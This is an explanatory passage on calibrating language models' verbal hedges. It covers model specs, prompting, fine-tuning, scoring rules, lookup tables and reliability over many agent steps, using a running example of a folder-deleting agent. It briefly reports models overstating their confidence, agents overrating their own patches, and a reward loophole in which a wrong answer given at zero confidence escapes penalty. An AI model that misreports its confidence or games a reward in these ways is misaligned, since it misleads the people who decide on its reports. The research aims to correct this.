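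The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier was more specific about hedges. Under its guidance, models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. They should be more explicit when they are less sure or when a mistake would do more harm. It suggested "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has one that could easily be wrong. Models should avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.

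These details may no longer apply, because the October 2026 revision retired most of the detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Two months before that revision, OpenAI had also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

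Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among its honesty norms. That norm applies to hedges, but it doesn't specify a probability that a program could use for Claude's "probably".

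OpenAI's 2025 guidance also makes hedges harder to convert into probabilities, because it ties them to the stakes. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a film's release date and 90% sure of a drug dose. Under the guidance, it should hedge the dose more readily. Hedged answers about doses would be right more often than hedged answers about films. A program that learned what "I think" means from medical questions would overestimate how often hedged answers are right when the agent was doing minor chores.

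On the other hand, some of the suggested hedges contain information that a percentage lacks. For example, "if my information is up to date" suggests looking up the latest information, which could be more useful to the cleaning agent than "80%".

### What the ranking of answers leaves open

The 2025 Model Spec ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking seems sensible, but it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging.

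To see why, give the first four outcomes 1, 0.7, 0 and −1 points, and a confident wrong answer −2. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average scores are

confident answer: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

hedged answer: 0.7p − (1 − p) = 1.7p − 1.

The model should decline to answer below 59% confidence, hedge between 59% and 77%, and answer plainly above that. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 2, the ranking stays the same, but the model should hedge up to 97%. Two companies could therefore train models on the same ranking and get hedges with very different meanings.

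Many tests don't even follow the ranking. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 68 on average if it guesses and 60 if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading is one reason models keep guessing. It doesn't reward hedging either, since "I think it's Lima" gets the same score as "Lima".

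### Prompts that ask a model to examine its own confidence

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* tested 16 models on ten sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, science and maths. It measured faithfulness with cMFG, the score from 0 to 1 for how well the decisiveness of a model's wording matches its internal confidence. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often didn't hedge at all, even when they answered the same question differently on repeated tries.

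Asking the models to express uncertainty helped, and the wording of the request made little difference overall. Even with the best simple prompt for each dataset, the models averaged only 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers then tried 12 strategies, all more elaborate, on five models. Worked examples with reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's average from 0.57 to 0.65 on three sets of factual questions, while giving it a personality lowered the average to 0.54. No strategy worked consistently for every model and dataset.

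MetaFaith ultimately proposes a method of the same name, in which one language model writes instructions for another. The instructions draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Some tell the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Others describe it as an agent that is very good at sensing when it might be wrong, and the most successful kind adds examples of hedging language to that description. A developer puts the resulting text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The method requires no training or access to the model's internals.

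These instructions raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty, with little effect on accuracy. The researchers averaged the results over 20 generated versions of the instructions, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular wording. They also used the same instructions for every dataset, which is some evidence that the method works on new questions.

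To test whether the talk of metacognition mattered, they removed it and kept the hedging examples. These are the scores on PopQA, given as a range where instructions written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to different results.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Examples and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
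| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The metacognitive framing helps, but the examples alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement, even though the researchers call the framing crucial. A developer could get much of the benefit by showing the model a good range of hedges.

Some of the prompts also give the hedges numerical values, as official word lists in intelligence work do. This doesn't ensure that the model's answers are right as often as those values imply.

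The best score in the table, 0.75, is no higher than a model could get by wording every answer as if it had a 50% chance of being right, so part of the gain may have come from adding moderate doubt to every answer.

The measurement is also noisy. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how decisive each answer sounded, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's. People preferred the answers written with MetaFaith to the simple prompt's answers 83% of the time, but the experiment didn't test whether people or programs made better decisions with them.

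### Does calibration for accuracy make hedges less faithful?

MetaFaith also tested methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy, and concluded that some make hedges less faithful. The most striking result was for SAR, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the most relevant parts of an answer. With SAR, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.13.

The score of 0.13 is suspiciously low. Suppose a model always chose the worst possible wording, sounding certain whenever its confidence was below 50% and completely unsure whenever it was above. It would still score 0.25 if its answers were spread over all ten confidence bands. So some bands must have been empty or scored differently.

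SAR also estimates an answer's uncertainty without rewriting the answer, so the fall probably comes from a change in the confidence that the words were compared with, not from worse hedging. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, had mixed effects. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions from 0.62 to 0.68 but lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.53.

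In most models, hedges weren't reliably more faithful on datasets where calibration for accuracy was better. This is the more convincing evidence that faithfulness and accuracy differ, so a developer who wants both has to measure each one.

### Training a model to use the right hedge

A prompt has to be supplied every time, and a model may not follow it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, could teach a model to hedge well without being asked. Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to do this. Tulu 3 8B has public versions from three successive stages of training. Without a request to hedge, their average faithfulness scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. With the best simple prompts, the scores were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55, so the later versions were slightly better at hedging on request but no better at doing it unprompted.

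Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains for hedging directly:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. A program measures how many of the answers agree with each other.
3. It inserts a hedge that matches the agreement. If 14 of 20 answers name payroll as a folder's owner, for example, it might turn "Payroll owns it" into "Payroll probably owns it".
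4. The model trains on the hedged answers.

The training data takes little work to produce because nobody has to supply the right answers. Eikema and colleagues found that the method brought models' hedges much closer to their sampling consistency on factual questions while preserving accuracy. However, it trains hedges to match the model's internal uncertainty, not whether the answer is correct, so a mistake that the model always repeats goes into the training examples with no hedge or a very confident one. The evaluation covered question answering, not decisions about actions.

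In April 2026, Cacioli tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum. The preregistered plan was to train the model to report its sampling consistency instead. That training failed, but a modified version tried afterwards worked better.

The failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary negative result because Cacioli couldn't drop it or change the definition of success. The later success is weaker evidence because Cacioli chose the modification after seeing what had gone wrong. Researchers who try many variations and report the best one will usually find something that appears to work. The modification would need a new test, planned in advance, preferably on other models and other kinds of question.

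This kind of training can go wrong when the examples are too similar. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to 80 of 100 training questions. Eighty of the labels are then "certain", so the model can match most of the labels by learning to write "certain" for every question. Adding more questions like these makes the problem worse. The training set needs enough questions on which the model's answers vary.

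Training can also teach a model to sound doubtful without making its doubt a useful sign of error, as happened with Gani and colleagues' small models. A developer who sees more hedges after training should therefore check whether they appear on correct or incorrect answers.

### Rewards that make honesty pay

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer is right, the model can overstate its confidence without lowering its score. A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving the best average score to a model that states its true probability of being right.

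The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of being right about a folder's owner. If it states a confidence of q, the average squared penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 stays the same whatever confidence the agent states, and the other term is zero only when q is 0.7. The table compares this penalty with one equal to the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome.

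| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent minimises the distance penalty by claiming to be certain, so a developer who chose this penalty would be training the model to exaggerate, even though the penalty looks just as reasonable.

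The squared penalty also has a loophole when used alone. The agent could deliberately name the wrong owner, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, closes the loophole by rewarding both accuracy and calibration. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared penalty. The honest answer now earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while the deliberate mistake earns 0. In general, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

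Damani and colleagues found that training only for correct answers made calibration worse, while their combined reward improved it without lowering accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that weren't in the training. Weighting several candidate answers by the models' confidence improved accuracy, so the confidence numbers were useful for choosing between answers. This doesn't show that they would help a model decide whether to take an action, such as deleting a folder.

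Unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, this method targets correctness, so a mistake lowers the reward even if the model makes it every time. But the method needs questions with known answers, and an agent's tasks often don't come with any. For example, it may take months for anyone to discover that a deleted folder was needed.

Damani and colleagues trained models to state numbers, but the same reward could in principle train hedges if each hedge had a fixed value. If "probably" is worth 0.75 and "almost certainly" is worth 0.95, the squared penalty is lower for whichever value is closer to the true probability. The model should switch from "probably" to "almost certainly" at the midpoint, 0.85. Training would then enforce the fixed values, which people can only ask each other to follow.

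A good reward may still leave errors that matter for action. In the table, overstating 70% as 80% adds only 0.01 to the average penalty, which is a very weak training signal. But at Ana and Ben's stakes, where the threshold is 75%, that error makes a program delete the folder and lose 0.2 points on average. Developers may therefore need to test calibration specifically around the threshold.

### Adjusting the doubt inside the model

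Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that how uncertain a model sounds depends largely on a single linear direction in that activity. Pushing the activity along this direction makes the wording more hesitant or more assertive, depending on which way it is pushed. The steered state is h + αv, where h is the original state, v is the direction and α sets how far to push.

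The feature was only moderately correlated with how much the models' sampled answers differed in meaning, so Ji and colleagues adjusted the wording to match that variation. This reduced confident false answers to short factual questions by about 30% on average. Some of the errors were hedged rather than corrected, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more accurate.

*MetaFaith* objects that the technique needs probes fitted beforehand and access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The probes could also fail on a new kind of task.

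Miao and Ungar's two-stage pipeline from March 2026 aims at correctness instead. It first estimates the model's accuracy from its internal activity, then steers the stated confidence towards that estimate.

But the pipeline can't be more accurate than the internal estimate it uses, which left at least 45% of the variation in one model's accuracy unexplained. A program that can read this estimate could skip the steering and compare the estimate directly with the action threshold. Steering is more useful when the reader is a person or another program that sees only text. Developers who can access a closed model only through its provider's interface can't use either approach.

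## How can a hedge be turned into a rule for acting?

A developer who can't make an agent's hedges reliable can still record how often the agent is right when it uses each one. With such a record, a program can turn a hedge into a decision:

1. Find the hedge in the agent's conclusion. If there isn't one, use the label "no hedge".
2. Look up how often this agent's conclusions with that hedge have been right on this kind of task.
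3. Work out how far off that figure could be, given the number of cases behind it.
4. Compare the resulting range with the action threshold, or with several thresholds if the agent has more than two options.
5. Act, check, ask or hold back, and record how the case turned out.
6. Start a new record when the model, the prompt or the kind of task changes, because hedge accuracy often doesn't carry over.

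Even finding the hedge can go wrong. Liu and colleagues had each model pick out the hedges in its own answers, and used GPT-4o mini when that failed. Duan and colleagues asked models to list their uncertainty phrases in a separate field, but GPT-3.5's lists for medical questions included "choice", "important" and "increased risk". Giving the agent a short list of permitted hedges would avoid most of these errors.

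The record also has to show whether the action would have been right, even when the agent didn't take it. When the cleaning agent leaves a folder alone, nobody normally finds out whether deleting it would have done harm. A record built only from deletions covers only the hedges on which the agent already acts, so someone has to investigate a random sample of the folders it left alone.

### Twenty right out of 31

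In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers were right. Suppose the cleaning agent has the same record when it says it is "fairly certain" that a folder is unused. Its hedge accuracy is then 20/31, or 64.5%.

With 31 cases, the long-run rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval contains every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error is the one that rate would produce. For n cases and an observed rate of r, its ends are

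(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives an interval of 47% to 79%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. They are also sensible for small records. After ten right answers out of ten, the textbook formula gives 100% with no margin of error, but the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Now suppose a right deletion gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, so the action threshold is 67%. At the observed rate, deleting loses 0.06 points on average. But it loses 0.59 points if the true rate is 47% and gains 0.37 if it is 79%, so we can't tell from the data whether deleting is the better choice.

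More data would help, but if the observed rate stayed at 64.5%, the program would need about 1,900 cases before the interval excluded the threshold. Waiting for that many would hardly be worthwhile, because the two choices are almost equally good when the rate is that close to the threshold. The main risk is that the true rate is near one end of the interval, and a few hundred cases would usually be enough to detect that.

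### Adding a cheap check

Suppose instead that a wrong deletion loses 4 points and that the agent can find out for certain whether anyone uses the folder, at a cost of 0.2 points. It would then delete the folder only if it is unused. If p is the probability that the folder is unused, the average scores are

delete now: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

check first: p − 0.2

leave alone: 0.

Checking beats leaving the folder alone when p is above 20%, and beats deleting immediately when p is below 95%.

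| True accuracy of "fairly certain" | Delete now | Check first | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | −1.65 | +0.27 | 0 |
| 64.5% | −0.77 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 79% | −0.05 | +0.59 | 0 |

Checking is best across the whole interval, so the program doesn't need a more precise estimate of the accuracy of "fairly certain". Checking would also have been best across the whole interval in the earlier case, because with a loss of 2 it is best between 20% and 90%.

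If a check subtracts c points and the loss is L, checking is best when p is between c and 1 − c/L. Coarse words can be good enough when this range is wide, which requires a small c. At c = 0.6, checking would be best only between 60% and 85%, and "fairly certain" would again be too vague. At c = 0.8, checking would never be better than both alternatives.

The check also has to be reliable. If it misses one in ten of the folders that people use, it is worthwhile only above 43%, just below the bottom of the interval. If it misses one in five, the threshold rises to 56%, and the data no longer show whether it is better to check or to leave the folder alone. A check that reads records from the same wrong server as the agent did would miss far more.

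Any hedge with an accuracy between 20% and 95% leads to the same decision, so the agent will check nearly everything and its choice of words will hardly matter. To save checks, the program needs a hedge whose whole accuracy interval is above 95%, which takes 73 cases in a row without an error, or 110 cases with one error. If a wrong deletion lost 100 points, skipping the check would require 99.8% accuracy, and the agent would need more than 1,900 right answers in a row to show it.

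### Counting and smoothing

Counting is the simplest way to build the lookup, but its main weakness is that estimates for rare hedges are imprecise. Liu and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 10 percentage points for a hedge with 50 uses and 5 points for one with 200. Those figures apply to a hedge that is right about 85% of the time. Near 65%, the uncertainty rises to about 13 and 7 points.

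Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, tries to get more out of the same data. It gives every phrase a value between 0 and 1 and takes the average value of the phrases in an answer as the answer's confidence, c. It then adjusts the values to minimise a penalty, which is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. If "fairly certain" always appears alone, its total penalty is

−20 log c − 11 log(1 − c),

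which is smallest at c = 20/31. So for answers with a single phrase, VOCAL's basic step gives the same result as counting.

VOCAL differs from counting when an answer contains several hedges, and when it smooths values across similar phrases. The smoothing adds a second penalty for each pair of phrases, equal to their similarity times the squared difference between their values. This keeps a rare phrase's value close to those of similar, more common phrases unless the data provide strong evidence against this.

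The similarity measure looks like a weak point because it compares spelling. It is the share of three-item sequences that two phrases have in common. If the items are letters, "likely" has a similarity of 0.67 with "unlikely" and zero with "probable". The smoothing would then pull "likely" towards its opposite but not towards its synonym.

Some of the fitted values clearly can't be used as probabilities. These values are for GPT-4o on science exam questions, shown next to the averages Duan and colleagues compiled from surveys of people.

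| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's average |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that models mean something different by these words, but a simpler explanation is that many of the phrases were rare. Eight of them, including "very likely", "because" and "can", have the same fitted value, 0.355, which is hard to explain unless each appeared in only a few of the 300 training answers. If "likely" appeared once, in a wrong answer, its Wilson interval would run from 0% to 79%.

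VOCAL is more useful for ranking answers. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41 with people's averages and about 0.6 with VOCAL. VOCAL also matched or beat some methods that need five sampled answers, though several of those did better on trivia. Its AUROC rose from about 0.52 to 0.60 when the training data increased from 100 to 500 examples, so it needs plenty of data too.

The values need another correction before they can be used with thresholds. Isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed accuracies while preserving their order, reduced GPT-4o's average calibration error on three datasets from 0.13 to 0.03.

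### Fitting to what people mean

A program can also convert hedges using human judgments, without any record of the model's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a mapper that does this for whole sentences. They had four leading models write answers with different degrees of doubt, collected five human ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 answers, and trained a small language model to predict the ratings.

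Unlike a lookup table, the mapper can handle new wording. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 rating the same sentences. It runs locally at almost no cost.

The error is low partly because of how the researchers cleaned the data. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence, which removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. This removed careless answers, but also answers from readers who disagreed. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% could be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". The mapper would return a single number for Ana and Ben, which would hide the disagreement.

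The bigger problem for an agent is that the mapper predicts how a reader will interpret a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. When GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 answered hard factual questions with a prompt telling them to hedge if unsure, the mapper's scores had calibration errors of 0.34 and 0.47, respectively. Making the mapper agree more closely with readers would not fix this problem.

The choice matters for "fairly certain." Duan and colleagues' table of human averages doesn't include the phrase, but it lists "fairly confident" at 76% and "reasonably certain" at 80%. With a loss of 2, a program that used 76% would delete the folder, for an expected gain of 0.28 points. The agent's record suggests a small loss instead.

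For a message from a human colleague, what people normally mean by a hedge is usually the better guide, and it is all a program has for a new agent with no record. The program can count this human meaning as a few imaginary cases, which real cases gradually outweigh. The 31 real cases alone give 20/31, or 64.5%, which is below the threshold of 66.7%. Adding ten imaginary cases at 76% gives (7.6 + 20)/41, or 67.3%, which is just above it. If ten imaginary cases can reverse a decision, the program should look for a way to check the claim.

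### Phrases as distributions

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase by a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution for "maybe", for example, could peak at 50% and fall to zero at 0% and 100%. In measuring calibration, an answer marked "maybe" then counts partly towards each confidence level the phrase covers.

Their correction changes the writer's words. For each pair of phrases, it estimates how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. It then chooses the replacements using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen quantity. For example, the correction might replace 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe".

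This makes sense as advice to people. On 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, the method suggested that radiologists should often write "may" instead of "present" or "likely" when they suspect edema, a build-up of fluid. A radiologist can follow that advice more easily than an instruction to "multiply your confidence by 0.8".

The transport method is less useful to a program. It may indicate that 30% of an agent's "likely" answers should be "maybe", but it doesn't identify which 30%, and choosing them at random adds noise. The program can instead keep the word and correct the probability assigned to it. In Wang and colleagues' tests of three language models on two datasets, the transport method left an average calibration error of 0.07, while simple binning, which assigns each group of phrases its observed accuracy, left 0.06.

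A single choice between deleting and holding back depends only on the average of a phrase's distribution, not on its spread. The spread matters when the agent can gather more evidence or when its owner wants protection against the worst case.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Some methods, such as split conformal prediction, turn a record of past cases into a formal guarantee. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, describes how a program using this method returns a set of answers instead of one. The program uses past cases to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. With a target of 90%, the agent might report that a folder's owner is "payroll or sales", and such sets would contain the true owner at least 90% of the time.

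The guarantee holds only on average across cases, so an agent could meet the 90% target by being almost always right on easy folders and right much less often on hard ones, which may be the ones people care about.

Selective prediction, in which the system answers or acts only in some cases, needs a guarantee about the cases it selects. A method called learn-then-test can provide one by testing each possible rule against past data. The test of the rule "delete when the agent is fairly certain" at a loss of 2 starts from the assumption that the rule is unsafe, with an error rate of at least one third. If the error rate were exactly one third, 11 or fewer errors in 31 cases would occur 68% of the time, so a record of 11 errors is no evidence that the rule is safe. To pass at the usual 5% level, the agent would need to be right in at least 26 of the 31 cases.

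Testing many hedges requires a stricter standard. If ten hedges are all exactly at the unsafe limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Learn-then-test can correct for this, but each hedge then needs more data.

Jiang and colleagues' system replaces an uncertain claim with a vaguer one that it can state without a hedge. It samples many answers to a question, gathers them into larger and larger sets, and writes a claim for each set that covers all the answers in it. "The largest US city is Los Angeles" might become "The largest US city is a coastal city", which is true of New York. The system uses learn-then-test to choose how vague the claims must be to reach the desired accuracy.

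An agent can sometimes act just as well on a vaguer claim. If the cleaning agent knows that either payroll or sales owns a folder, it should leave the folder alone, whichever team it is. But the vaguer claim has to keep the information that the decision depends on. "Some team created this folder" is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to leave the folder alone.

All these guarantees assume that past and future cases come independently from the same source. That assumption can easily fail for an agent. The company may update the model, or the agent may finish the old project folders and move on to payroll data. The guarantees include no way to detect such changes, so the program has to keep checking a sample of cases even after a hedge has passed.

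A wide middle option protects against such changes and against small samples. In the example with a loss of 4, the accuracy of "fairly certain" could fall from 64.5% to 21% and checking would still be the best choice. The 18-point average error that Liu and colleagues found when they moved hedge tallies between datasets would not change that choice.

### When the model gives a range

The Wilson interval describes uncertainty about the agent's record, but a model can also give a range for a single case. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a lower probability, the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities of all possible answers must add up to no more than 1.

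Suppose the agent gives 47–79% for "unused" and 21–53% for "in use". The lower bounds add up to 0.68, and the 0.32 needed to reach 1 measures how undecided the agent is about the probabilities. An agent that gave exactly 50% to each answer would have a remainder of zero, even though it would be just as unsure which answer was right.

A probability range could distinguish between the two folders that the agent called "probably unused", one after reading every access record and the other after reading only its name. The agent might give 75–85% for the first and 40–95% for the second. The wider range would suggest that reading more about the second folder could help.

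Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the ranges work this way. They had GPT-5 mini infer a letter-scrambling rule from examples. Given more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges left less probability unassigned, but the uncertainty it stated as a single number stayed high.

There is no single accepted rule for acting on a range. Maximin favors the option with the best worst case, and maximax favors the one with the best possible case. For a range of 47–79% and a loss of 2, deleting scores between −0.59 and +0.37, so maximin favors leaving the folder alone and maximax favors deleting it. With a loss of 4 and the cheap check, both rules favor the check. Maximin seems the safer default in software that can do irreversible damage, though it will rule out many worthwhile actions when the ranges are wide.

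A model's stated range is not guaranteed to contain the true rate. Yang and colleagues mostly tested whether the ranges help separate right answers from wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.86 with either ranges or a single stated confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.73 with a single confidence to 0.79 with ranges. A program would still need to record how often the agent is right when its lower probability is, for example, about 50%.

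### Why not just ask for a number?

A developer who can keep records, fit values and run checks could presumably also ask the agent for a percentage. This is usually worth trying when the developer controls the agent's prompts. Numbers allow finer distinctions than hedging words, and ordinary code can compare them with a threshold. In RiskEval, making this comparison in code improved every model's score on the hardest questions.

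But a stated percentage needs a lookup too, as GPT-5.2's inflated 95% ratings showed. Someone has to measure how often answers rated 95% are correct, just as they would for answers marked "fairly certain".

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between percentages and phrases matters less once both are corrected for calibration error. They compared percentages with phrases from a fixed list of 12, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before correction, the average calibration error was 0.35 for percentages and 0.18 for phrases. After the same standard correction, it was about 0.08 for both, and the Brier scores were nearly equal.

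The better signal for ranking answers depends on the model. Tao and colleagues tested both signals on hard factual questions, prompting the models to hedge when unsure.

| Model | AUROC of hedges | AUROC of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The hedge scores count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some models may have scored better because they refused at the right times. All of these models are also at least a year old. Still, which signal works better depends on the model. Numbers were nearly useless for Claude Sonnet 4, as hedges were for GPT-5.

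A program sometimes has to rely on hedges because it receives only finished text from a person or a system it can't question. Asking for a confidence rating can also change the agent's behaviour, and in one case it more than doubled the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered. Where a developer can collect both hedges and ratings, a few hundred checked cases would show which one the threshold should be based on.

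## What happens over many steps and between several models?

A lookup rule handles one hedge and one action, but the cleaning agent may list folders, read access records, look up owners, write notes and send a list of candidates to another model before any command deletes a file. An error in any of these steps can spoil the result, and a later step can drop a hedge from an earlier one.

### Twenty steps at 95%

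If N steps each succeed with probability p and their errors are independent, all N succeed with probability p^N. For 20 steps at 95%, that is 0.95^20, or 36%. A rule that allows each step when it is 95% likely to succeed would therefore produce an error in about two out of three 20-step runs.

The 36% figure depends heavily on the steps succeeding or failing independently. If all 20 steps succeed or fail together, for example because they all rely on the agent having opened the right server's records, the whole run succeeds 95% of the time. If every run instead has exactly one failed step, equally likely to be any of the 20, each step still succeeds 95% of the time but no run is free of errors.

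In practice, errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, command-line and science tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. If that ratio is 12 and the average step still succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of an error after a correct step is about 3.2%. Then 51% of 20-step runs (0.95 × 0.968^19) would have no errors.

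Agents also recovered from some mistakes, solving the task in 30.5% of Rahman and colleagues' runs that contained one. If that rate applied to the independent case, success would rise from 36% to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.305, or about 55%. Recovery depended on the task and the environment's feedback. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but corrected them after feedback such as error messages. Agents operating computers were more likely to notice a mistake but remain stuck.

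*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with invented numbers to show how much recovery matters in longer runs. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do.

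In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the independence formula with real results. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't check every intermediate subtask. Wan and colleagues also think a model that handles the early part of a workflow tends to handle the rest.

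Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant failure rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. He later revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which argues that the chance falls as the task continues, so long tasks go better than his first model predicts. The 36% is a reasonable first guess when a developer knows nothing else about an agent, but they shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

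### Confidence in a step and in the task

An agent can be 99% sure that its next command will list a folder's contents and still have little idea whether the whole clean-up will succeed. It can also be unsure whether a search will work, but a failed search hardly matters because the agent can search again.

There is also no obvious way to combine step confidences. If three steps have confidences of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.95, the product is 0.56, the average is 0.85, the lowest is 0.60 and the last is 0.95. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, average and lowest values as three measures of confidence in a run, and notes that one failed step can make the whole run fail, however confident the agent was in the others.

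The alternative is to ask the model at each step for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give this estimate in text-based games and a simulated shop. The training rewarded each step's confidence using a Brier score based on how the run ended. When the model trained on its own live attempts at household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and its success rate didn't drop.

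The trained model mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In tests on recorded runs, a formula that used only the step's position and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Such an agent could usefully hand over a hard task at the start, but its owner couldn't rely on it to notice halfway through that an attempt had gone wrong.

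### Predicted and actual success

Larger models also overestimate their chances. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a further version, the copy reviewing the patch was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

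| Model | Actual success | Predicted from the patch | AUROC, before work | AUROC, from the patch | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A program that took GPT's 73% at face value would accept a typical patch as long as a bad patch did no more than 2.7 times as much harm as a good one did good. At the true rate of 35%, the program should accept the patch only if that ratio is at most 0.54.

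The estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones. Reading the patch seemed to make them slightly worse at this, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the patch failed.

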